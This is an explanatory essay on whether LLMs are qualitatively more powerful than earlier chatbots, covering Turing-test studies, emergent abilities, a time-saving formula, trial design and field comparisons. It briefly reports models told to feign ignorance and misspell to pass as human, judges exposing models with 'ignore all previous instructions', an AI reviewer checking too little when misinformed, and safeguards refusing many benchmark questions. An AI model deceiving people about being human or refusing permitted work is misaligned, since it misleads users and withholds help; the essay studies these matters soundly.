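People sometimes use an easier standard, under which a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, and that he didn't propose it as the criterion. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 would have passed by that standard overall, even without a persona, and ELIZA would have come close among the Prolific judges.

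### The same score for very different tools

GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 21 per cent and ELIZA, from 1966, scored 23 per cent, so judges found the two about equally easy to tell from a person. But GPT-4o could write a working program to rename a folder of photographs, and ELIZA could not, so this score doesn't measure how useful a tool is.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored higher than ELIZA, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group. With the persona, its score rose from 36 to 73 per cent. The network was the same in both conditions, and a few lines about slang and shyness did not improve its programming or its knowledge of chemistry.

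Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the claim that the models passed, since every system needs some instructions and ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. This seems right. If the question is whether an LLM can pass for human, it is fair to give it good directions, as a director would give an actor. But good directions don't make the score a better measure of what else the model can do.

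The dependence on prompts reveals a limitation. The plain prompt told the models to convince the judge they were human, but they didn't work out how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take. A user who wants other kinds of work from a model may also have to spell out what good work looks like.

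The earlier experiment suggests which instructions help a model pass as human. GPT-4 passed in 6 per cent of games with the worst prompt and 50 per cent with the best, though the worst prompt played only 18 games. The best prompt told the model that it was bad at maths, didn't know much and often misspelled words. Telling a model to make more spelling mistakes generally raised its score. Solving a difficult sum instantly shows that a model is a machine, so to do well in this test it has to hide some useful abilities.

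### What the judges went by

Few judges asked questions that resembled work tasks. Jones and Bergen classified the judges' strategies and found small talk in 61 per cent of games and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions that Turing suggested.

The reasons judges gave were similar. The most common reasons concerned style, such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase (27 per cent), followed by how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Some judges just had a feeling. Those who thought a partner was human because it didn't know something tended to be right.

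Judges did badly when they asked about the weather or human experiences, probably because a model's training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love. They did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, though the people who thought of these tricks may have been better judges anyway.

Several of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought it was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. By the 2020s people had learned to expect chatbots to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA, which answers questions with questions, is neither. Its users in the 1960s had no such expectations. ELIZA's score therefore depends partly on what other chatbots are like, and could change even if its script didn't.

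The same reasoning explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the real participants. Judges compare what they read with their own idea of a person, and a model playing a shy teenager might fit that idea better than a real person who types stiffly. Jones and Bergen suggest that the real participants might have done equally well if someone had told them to play the part too.

### Longer conversations, other languages and speech

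Judges might notice more if they had longer than five minutes. In the five-minute games, those who spent longer with Llama 3.1 were more accurate. To test this, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 people from Prolific, and didn't let anyone stop before fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The extra time didn't help judges against the LLMs. They picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Nobody has yet shown what would happen over several hours, or with expert judges who have money at stake.

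Other researchers have got similar results in text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. In 36 games, the judge's final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The experiment was small, but its result agrees with that of the larger one. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) used 1,916 human judges to test conversation and other tasks, such as captioning pictures.

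The results are different for speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took GPT-4o's spoken English for a human's only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers, and none of the eleven systems tested reached 40 per cent. Someone who heard these systems might be much less impressed than someone who read equally good answers in a transcript.

Models that score higher on other tests don't always imitate people more convincingly. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), LLMs wrote imitations of group discussions on social media. Llama 3 70B's were more convincing than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o scored higher on most tests of knowledge and programming.

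### What passing is worth

The best defence of the Turing test is that it measures substitutability rather than intelligence. Jones and Bergen use the term to mean whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. They point out that this matters for jobs that consist of brief conversations, for online friendships and romances, and for fraud. A program that passes would help a swindler get thousands of people to hand over their social security numbers.

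Old and new chatbots differ greatly on this measure. An LLM with the right prompt can pass for a stranger in a text chat, while ELIZA convinced only a minority of judges. This is some evidence that LLMs can do a kind of task that ELIZA couldn't, and the difference would matter to a game developer who wants believable characters. It is weaker evidence about the voice assistants of the 2010s, which weren't in the experiment and were built for tasks like setting alarms.

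For most purposes, though, talking like a person is only part of doing that person's work. Someone on an airline's help desk talks to customers but also rebooks their flights. A model could chat for fifteen minutes, seem entirely human, promise a seat on the morning flight and never book it. It would still pass a Turing test, because the judge assesses only the conversation. A customer who does get the seat is unlikely to mind that the program sounded like a machine.

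Beliefs about who wrote something can also distort people's opinion of its content. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by LLMs. They were less likely to agree with the ones they thought an AI had written, whether or not it had. People comparing two systems should therefore not be told which is which. Even then, they may misjudge a tool they have used for real work, as programmers have when estimating how much time AI saves them.

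One advantage of the Turing test over a fixed list of questions is that judges can ask whatever they like and follow up on the answers. A developer can't prepare for all of that, so the test is a good way to expose a system that only handles requests its developer anticipated. To compare tools, researchers could give judges the same freedom but have them ask for a piece of work, then check whether they got it.

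## What exactly does the claim say, and what would a fair test look like?

People who call LLMs "qualitatively more powerful" than earlier chatbots may mean any of four things:

- LLMs complete tasks that no earlier chatbot could complete at all.
- LLMs handle many kinds of task without a developer programming each kind.
- LLMs arrived far above the level that earlier progress had led people to expect.
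- LLMs are good enough to save time on work where an earlier chatbot did not.

A tool can satisfy one version of the claim and fail another. A translation program that improved a little every year for thirty years might at some point become worth using without ever jumping ahead of its trend. Each version therefore needs a separate result that would refute it.

### From impossible to possible

"Impossible" has to mean impossible in practice, since a developer could in principle write an ELIZA script for almost anything. A reasonable definition is that the system almost never completes a task that users request but no developer has prepared for.

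An exercise with a robot dog at Anthropic shows what the evidence can look like. In August 2025, employees who were not robotics experts tried to operate the robot, one team with Claude's help and the other with only the internet. The organisers had first tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, then the current model, could do the tasks alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did everything the human teams had completed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

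Because the tasks stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the newer model and the software around it. Both models were LLMs, so the exercise doesn't compare LLMs with anything older, but it does show that "LLMs can do this" is incomplete without the name of a model.

Showing that a system can't do something is harder than showing that it can. If an earlier chatbot fails all of 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Researchers therefore need to choose thresholds, such as under 10 per cent for the earlier chatbot and over 50 per cent for the LLM. The claim fails for a kind of task if the LLM misses its threshold, or if an earlier chatbot does about as well as the LLM when set up by a competent developer who has not seen the test requests. If the claim held for only one kind of task, it would be literally true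 but would matter little unless people wanted that task done.

### Breadth

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built by researchers at OpenAI, comes close to measuring breadth. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. On a subset of 220, graders compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time.

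Nobody had written a separate program for each of these tasks, whereas the developer of an Alexa skill would have had to. But the test excludes physical work and tasks that require proprietary software or talking to other people. It therefore leaves out much of what an office worker does, and also the thermostats and alarms that voice assistants handle well.

On this reading, a fair test would compare the developer time that each additional kind of task takes with an LLM and with an intent-based assistant. The claim would fail if LLMs succeeded on only a few kinds of task. It would also fail if they did well only where a developer had added instructions and tools for that kind of task, because they would then need developer work for each new kind, as intent-based assistants do, even if they wrote more fluently.

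### A jump above the trend

The research group AI Impacts has tried to find out how often technologies leap ahead of their past progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a leap in years:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, gaining those 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention represents a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be an obvious departure from it.

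Large robust jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found only ten events that produced one across 38 trends, most of which were chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight of explosive. But AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was less than ten years ahead in recognising images, and chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Penicillin didn't produce one in American deaths from syphilis either, so a technology can fail this test and still be extremely useful.

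The measure is awkward to apply to chatbots because the result depends on how fast the earlier programs were improving. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the best voice assistant could complete 5 per cent of a fixed set of requests in 2022, and an LLM completed 25 per cent a year later. If the assistants had been gaining one percentage point a year, the jump is 19 years. If they had been gaining a fifth of a point, it is 99 years. If they hadn't been improving at all, the formula divides by zero, and any progress counts as an infinite jump. Anyone who wants to find a large jump can always choose requests that the older programs never learned to complete, and AI Impacts deliberately avoided such measures.

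Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps, each worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, when measured against a linear or exponential trend, but none when measured against a hyperbolic one. The same problem affects AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the results that others read as exponential growth, and predicts a plateau in the near future unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning models. Progress had not levelled off by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

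A trend can also become steeper without jumping. Researchers can look for this by fitting one straight line to all the scores, then two lines that meet at a possible break, and finding the break that improves the fit most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds a break in April 2024, after which models improved 1.95 times as fast. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about research experiments, finds a break in December 2025. The dates differ because the two measure different abilities. Both analyses compare LLMs only with other LLMs, so they can't show whether LLMs were a jump over what came before.

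To refute the claim of a jump, someone would need to score the best earlier chatbots from each year on a fixed, reasonable set of requests and find that LLMs were less than ten years ahead of the trend in those scores. Researchers could rerun ELIZA and ALICE, but they may not be able to rerun old versions of the voice assistants, because those ran on company servers.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

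People who think LLMs made a jump often cite "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then improve sharply.

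Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharpness may be an artifact of how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores that count only exactly correct answers can jump while the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens rises smoothly.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. If a problem has ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem 0.1 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the final answers would say that the ability appeared suddenly.

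*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a real case of a sudden jump in scores. Of nineteen models, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. But the smaller models' accuracy on each step predicted how well the larger models would do on every step except the last. Since the last step was a simple division, the most likely explanation for the jump is that errors had accumulated across the steps.

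The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares performance with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions, scores began to rise only when the loss fell below a certain point, even when the researchers used continuous measures instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that a model may pick up a skill in one training run but not in another that differs only in its random starting point. The chance of picking up the skill can increase gradually with model size, even though any single series of models appears to jump.

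*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on what the measure is for. The finer measure is better for predicting how the next model will perform. Even if the jump disappears on that measure, it may be real for a user, because someone who needs a script to rename a folder of photographs gets nothing from one that crashes on the tenth line, even if the first nine are right.

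This dispute is about small and large LLMs. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every example, LLMs could still do far more than Alexa did in 2018.

### When does using the tool pay?

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. Asking a system to do it takes a minutes, checking the result takes k minutes, and the result is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the user gives up and does the task by hand. The expected time is then

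a + k + (1 − p)H

Using the system pays only if this is less than H, or in other words if

pH > a + k

The left side is the time the system saves on average by succeeding, and the right side is the time the user spends on every attempt, successful or not. Here are three cases for a task that takes an hour by hand.

| System | Asking (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Success | Expected time (minutes) |
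|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, result easy to check | 5 | 10 | 70% | 33 |
| LLM, result hard to check | 5 | 40 | 70% | 63 |
| Intent-based assistant | 1 | 0 | 5% | 58 |

With the same success rate, the same LLM nearly halves the time in the first case and wastes three minutes in the second. The assistant can do only one task in twenty, but it fails at once on the others, so the user loses only a minute. It saves more time than the LLM whenever the LLM's work takes more than 35 minutes to check. The claim that LLMs have crossed the point where they save time would fail if pH were no greater than a + k on most of people's actual work. It would also fail if an earlier chatbot had already crossed that point on the same work.

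A tool can cross the break-even point without any sudden improvement. If asking takes 5 minutes and checking takes 10, the user breaks even at a success rate of 25 per cent. On average, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time adds three minutes per task, and one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time saves three. That small change in the model could make people switch from never using it to using it every day.

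The formula also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. If p is 1, the hour's work still takes 15 minutes, so the speed-up can't exceed four. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from GDPval's figures that the limit for GPT-5 on those tasks was 3.6. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That is true of the model's work alone, but a person who has to hand in the work needs the speed-up after an expert has reviewed the output and redone what fails, which is between 1.12 and 1.39 in the GDPval paper.

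Users can try again after a failure. If a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, one retry would cut the expected time in the table's first row from 33 minutes to about 25. That estimate is optimistic, because a model that fails a task once is probably more likely than average to fail it again.

The numbers also differ between people. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar formula in which workers choose how thoroughly to check. Before AI, only their efficiency at the task mattered, but now their ability to check work they didn't do matters too. A beginner who needs a whole day to write a contract has a lot to gain from an LLM, but may need another day to check whether the LLM's contract is any good. We may therefore learn little about beginners from a trial with experts, and vice versa.

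### Errors that get through

So far the formula assumes that checking finds every error. Suppose instead that the user in the table's first row misses one bad result in ten. The LLM gets 30 per cent of tasks wrong, so 3 per cent of the finished work contains an unnoticed error. The measured time per task falls slightly, to about 31 minutes, because users don't redo work they wrongly believe is right.

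Lijo calculates how long an unnoticed error must take to fix before the tool stops saving time. He divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives 28.8 ÷ 0.03, or 960 minutes (16 hours), if we assume that people working by hand make no errors. The LLM still saves time overall if an unnoticed error takes less than 16 hours to put right, which is probably true of a mistake in a dinner seating plan but clearly not of one in a drug dose.

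Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write without AI. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Researchers who only timed them would conclude that the second analyst benefited far more from AI.

Lijo also tested this in an experiment in which one AI reviewed another AI's draft briefs, each containing nine figures. When he told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. This result may not apply to people, but overconfident users in a trial would also check too little, which would make the tool look faster than it is.

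### Choosing the tasks

A fair test starts with a sample of tasks, drawn before anyone has seen how either system does on them. An enthusiast choosing the tasks would include writing a sonnet and a sorting algorithm, while a sceptic might choose counting the letters in a word. Researchers could instead ask a random sample of people to write down everything they needed to get done at a computer or phone in a week, and draw tasks from those lists. A log of requests to a voice assistant would be a worse source, because people soon stop asking for things that never work.

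The list would need occasional updates. METR has pointed out that people take on different work once they have AI, so a tool's effects on their old tasks, on their new tasks and on the value of what they produce can be very different. When comparing old and new chatbots, it makes sense to report results separately for tasks people already had and tasks they started doing because of LLMs.

Existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models, would be much cheaper to use, but they have three problems that matter here.

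A benchmark may reward something other than useful work. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, counts a software change as correct if it passes automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes made by recent AI agents. If a 70 per cent success rate is really 35 per cent, the expected time in the table's first row rises from 33 minutes to 54. The same problem affects broader measures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. No model met the standard Epoch expects from an employee, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

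The way refusals are scored can also change the result greatly. Claude Fable 5 got 93.18 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but its safeguards blocked many of them, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score falls to 55.56 per cent if refusals count as failures. A test of tools should count them as failures, since the user didn't get an answer. But like the voice assistant's failures, they take little effort to deal with, because nobody has to check a refusal.

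A benchmark that suits one system is often too easy or too hard for another. Epoch AI found it difficult to compare even GPT-3 with GPT-5, because later models had got close to full marks on most of the benchmarks where GPT-3 had more than a negligible score. The gap between a 2015 voice assistant and a 2026 LLM is probably wider. A sample of real tasks, ranging from setting alarms to preparing tax returns, would at least include some of suitable difficulty for each system.

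GDPval avoids some of these problems by using real work and human graders. But each task comes with complete instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. In ordinary use, people make vague requests, so a fair test should use those requests as people word them.

### Choosing the baselines

Uplift is how much a tool changes a person's speed, success or quality of work compared with some alternative. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of LLM uplift. One said that programmers had autocomplete and other aids before they had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool. Comparing Copilot with a plain text editor therefore measures something different from comparing it with the tools programmers already used.

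A test of LLMs against earlier chatbots needs at least these groups:

- people with no tool beyond their usual software
- people with a search engine that gives no AI answers
- people with an intent-based assistant
- people with an LLM

The LLM might easily beat the assistant and still be no better than a search engine, so a fair test should compare it with both. The test should also include a specialised program where one exists, because someone who wants to work out a mortgage can use a mortgage calculator instead of Alexa or Claude.

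For the test to be fair, the older system's developer should also get a reasonable amount of time, perhaps a month, to prepare for the general kinds of task in the sample without seeing the actual requests. The results should include the cost of that work. Anyone who writes special instructions or connects tools for the LLM should follow the same rules.

### Assigning people and grading their work

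If people choose their own tool, the most enthusiastic and skilled users may choose the LLM, and their results will make it look better than it is. A fair test should therefore assign tools at random. This works only if people accept the tool they are assigned, and METR (2026) had trouble with this in its trials with software developers because some of the most active users of AI were unwilling to work without it.

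Paskov and colleagues heard about several other difficulties. People in the control group can easily open a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in a drug trial would struggle to get the drug. Some researchers give participants restricted laptops, and others offer an amnesty afterwards so that they can exclude data from people who admit to cheating. Companies sometimes change a model during a trial without telling anyone. Skill with AI also varies, and someone who has never used an LLM may get little from it on the first day and much more six months later.

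Participants will know whether they are using an LLM, and may work differently because of what they expect from it. Graders don't need to know, so they should see only the finished work, in random order and in the same format. They may still be able to tell which model was used. In GDPval, graders might have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The experts also agreed only 71 per cent of the time about which piece of work was better, so each piece needs more than one grader.

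Most of this trouble disappears for tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a script that renames 500 files correctly. But a test with only such tasks would favour whichever system is better at them, and LLM developers train their models on tasks like these.

### Answers in the training data

An LLM's training data may include the answers to a test. If it does, the LLM's score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new work. An intent-based assistant can have the same advantage if its developer has seen the questions, but that is easy to find out because someone must have written the intents.

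The safest remedy is to use material that didn't exist when the developers collected the training data. Lijo built the briefs in his experiment from company filings made after that date. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder version, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best of these attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their results can't be compared directly with the others.

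Private tasks work too, as long as they stay private. A request like "sort out the seating for my sister's wedding, given these 84 guests and who isn't speaking to whom" is unlikely to have an answer on the internet.

### How many people, and what would count as failure?

The number of people depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose 40 per cent of people succeed with the older tool and 70 per cent with the LLM, and each person does one task. The usual formula for the number in each group is

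n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 39

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. So about 40 people per group are enough. Telling 40 per cent from 50 per cent would take about 385 per group. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total, enough to detect a big difference between two groups but not a small one. Anyone who believes LLMs are a different kind of tool should expect a big difference.

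Even a trial of the right size tests only one set of tasks and one kind of participant. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if researchers repeated METR's first trial of programmers, and the results varied as much as they do in medicine and economics, they could plausibly find anything from a 55 per cent cut in working time to a 193 per cent increase.

Before the trial begins, the researchers should publish the result that would refute the claim. For example, the claim about breadth might fail unless people with the LLM succeed at least 20 percentage points more often than people with the best alternative, in more than half of the task categories. The claim that LLMs are worth using might fail unless they lower the average total time, including time spent checking the output and correcting any errors that an independent audit finds later. Setting these numbers early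 matters more than their exact values, because otherwise believers can blame a bad result on the prompt, and sceptics can dismiss a good one by saying the tasks never needed intelligence. It would help if someone from each side signed the plan.

### A trial that comes close

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot with several of these features. All participants had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

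Both groups had an LLM, so the pilot provides no direct evidence about earlier chatbots. But researchers could use the same design with an intent-based assistant or a search engine in place of Opus 4.6. They would measure how far the people with the older tool got in eight hours, and how long the people with the LLM took to get equally far. If that took seven and a half hours, the LLM would be a slightly better version of the same thing, at least for this task. If it took ten minutes, a 48-fold speed-up, it would be hard to argue that the LLM was merely more fluent.

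The design is good because a program's running time is an objective measure with no pass mark, so it can show small improvements as well as large ones. But some people might refuse to take part if one group had to use an older tool, as developers did in METR's trials. A single task also can't test how wide a range of work the tool can do.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes 50 tasks that people would repeat with each new model, for about $10,000 a time. Researchers would measure how long each task takes with the latest model, but only estimate how long it takes without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Estimating saves a lot of money, but if the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the reported speed-up is twice the true one. For a comparison with earlier chatbots, it would be worth paying some people to do the tasks without AI.

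## What happened when old and new chatbots were tested side by side?

Researchers and companies have mostly compared old and new chatbots on single jobs, such as answering customers' questions or coaching people who feel low, rather than on a broad sample of everyday requests. LLM chatbots usually got more done in customer service. In mental health and nutrition, users seem to have done about equally well with either, though most of those trials were too small to rule out a real difference.

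### Looking things up

Kernan Freire, Wang and Niforatos (2024), in *Chatbots in Knowledge-Intensive Contexts*, built two assistants for factory workers. Both could find work instructions and record how a worker had solved a problem. One used intents, and the other used GPT-3.5 with retrieval, in which a program first searches a set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The researchers recruited 55 design students to stand in for factory workers and gave them ten minutes to complete eight tasks.

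The median student using the LLM completed all eight tasks, compared with seven for the intent-based assistant. Students rated the LLM's usability at 60 out of 100 and the intent-based assistant's at 45. They also finished faster with the LLM (301 seconds against 376), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the researchers tested the intent-based assistant in August 2022 and the LLM in November 2023, and ChatGPT came out in between. The second group had probably had a year to get used to this kind of chatbot. Students also reported their own success by ticking a box, so a wrong answer that sounded right would have counted as a success. One student said they had believed whatever instructions the LLM gave.

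Some of the other differences favoured the older system, which could show pictures and offered buttons with suggested replies. The researchers also spent much more time developing it, though they didn't report how many hours each system took. If the LLM did slightly better after less work, that matters to anyone paying for a chatbot.

In *Complexity aware cascade architecture for improving user satisfaction in conversational AI*, Satrio and Fitrianah (2026) randomly assigned 150 people to three versions of a customer-service bot that answered questions about essential oils. The first version relied only on intent recognition. The second also searched documents when its confidence in the recognised intent was low. The third could pass the hardest requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

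Everyone tried five tasks and then rated how they had gone. The share who said all five had gone well was 24 per cent with intents only, 68 per cent with search and 86 per cent with the LLM. Median satisfaction on a five-point scale rose from 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.4. The increase in task success from search to the LLM was not statistically significant (p = 0.107), so Satrio and Fitrianah conclude that the LLM mainly improved people's experience.

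Their data don't really support that conclusion. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 82 people per group to detect a rise from 68 to 86 per cent reliably, and this one had 50. It is also unclear whether the middle version used an LLM. In one place the paper describes a bot that only displays the passages it finds, but in another it describes a small language model, Phi-3-mini, writing the reply. If the second description is right, the biggest improvement came when the researchers first added an LLM.

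The ratings also look generous. About a quarter of the people who used the intents-only bot said everything had gone well, although one task was a question chosen to be outside its training and another required original writing.

### Companies that replaced a scripted bot

In a field experiment, people bring their own problems, and the company usually has records of what happened next. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of a support bot that Microsoft's developers use when they can't log in or get access to something. The old version led them through menus to a link that might help. The new one used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to answer typed questions using the same documents. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, randomly assigned each session to one of the two versions.

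Between May and October 2023, users asked for a human engineer in 17.1 per cent of the 578 sessions with the old bot and 7.9 per cent of the 835 sessions with an LLM. Engineers got between 5 and 20 cases a week and allowed ten minutes for each, so halving the number would save them only about 100 minutes a week at most. Some users who didn't ask for an engineer may have given up or believed a wrong answer.

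In the largest and most recent comparison, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues replaced a bot at their company, T-Tech, that handled questions about bonuses for inviting friends. The old bot recognised 29 intents and followed 20 scripted scenarios. The new one is an LLM agent that can look up a customer's records and search the company's documents. For eight days they randomly assigned customers to one of the two bots, producing about 17,500 conversations with each.

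| Outcome | Scripted bot | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

A conversation can close without the customer's problem being solved, but it's unlikely that customers were simply giving up more often with the new bot, because they came back less and assessors who didn't know which bot they were reading found fewer errors. Most of the fall in errors came from actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which dropped from 17.1 to 1.5 per cent. We would expect this if the old bot had been forcing requests into the nearest of its 20 scenarios.

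Customers didn't rate the agent any higher. The small difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and customers rated only about one conversation in ten.

The scripted bot had already closed nearly two-thirds of conversations. The agent roughly halved the share that reached a person, much as the LLM did at Microsoft.

T-Tech had to do a lot of preparation. An AI agent based on GPT-5.2 checked 8,680 statements from operators' past replies against the company's documents and customer records, and staff reviewed the findings and used them to fill gaps in the documents. The company also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 4,270 old conversations. But in an earlier trial, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2 per cent of conversations without that training, compared with 84.4 per cent for the trained model. The company preferred its own model to control costs and avoid depending on a supplier.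 With either model, its developers mainly had to supply information about the bonuses and no longer had to script each conversation.

Another experiment at T-Tech shows that this doesn't work for every job. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, used an LLM to suggest an operator's next step, such as which button to click or what to write. It cut operators' time per customer from 125 seconds with a scripted chatbot to 105 seconds, and problems were resolved correctly about as often.

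The researchers also tested general-purpose LLMs given only a prompt. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, picked the right kind of action 48 per cent of the time, while a much smaller model trained on recordings of operators at work did so 79 per cent of the time. Much of the knowledge needed for this job was in the operators' habits, and someone would have had to write it all down before it could go in a prompt. The company takes about two weeks to add a new procedure, much longer than it takes to type a sentence into ChatGPT.

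### Woebot with and without an LLM

Woebot is a chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question negative thoughts. Writers and clinicians scripted everything it said. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a cut-down version of Woebot with one that added an LLM. The researchers all worked for Woebot Health, which makes the bot.

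The researchers recruited 160 American adults in October 2023. An outside contractor randomly assigned 81 of them to the generative version and 79 to the rules-based one, and neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which. The trial lasted two weeks.

| Outcome | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the bot after three days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
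| Bond with the bot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Bot summed up the user's problem correctly | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Users with no message flagged as concerning | 75% | 83% |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |
| Guessed correctly which version they had | 66% | 34% |

The clearest difference was in how well the bot identified the user's problem. Each version summed up the problem the user described and asked if the summary was right, and users of the generative version said yes far more often. But this had no visible effect on how satisfied they were or how close they felt to the bot.

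Woebot Health suggests that the exercises work on the user's own thoughts, so the bot doesn't need to understand them perfectly. Asking "Am I hearing you correctly?" may also seem considerate even when the bot has misunderstood. ELIZA's therapist script worked without any knowledge for similar reasons.

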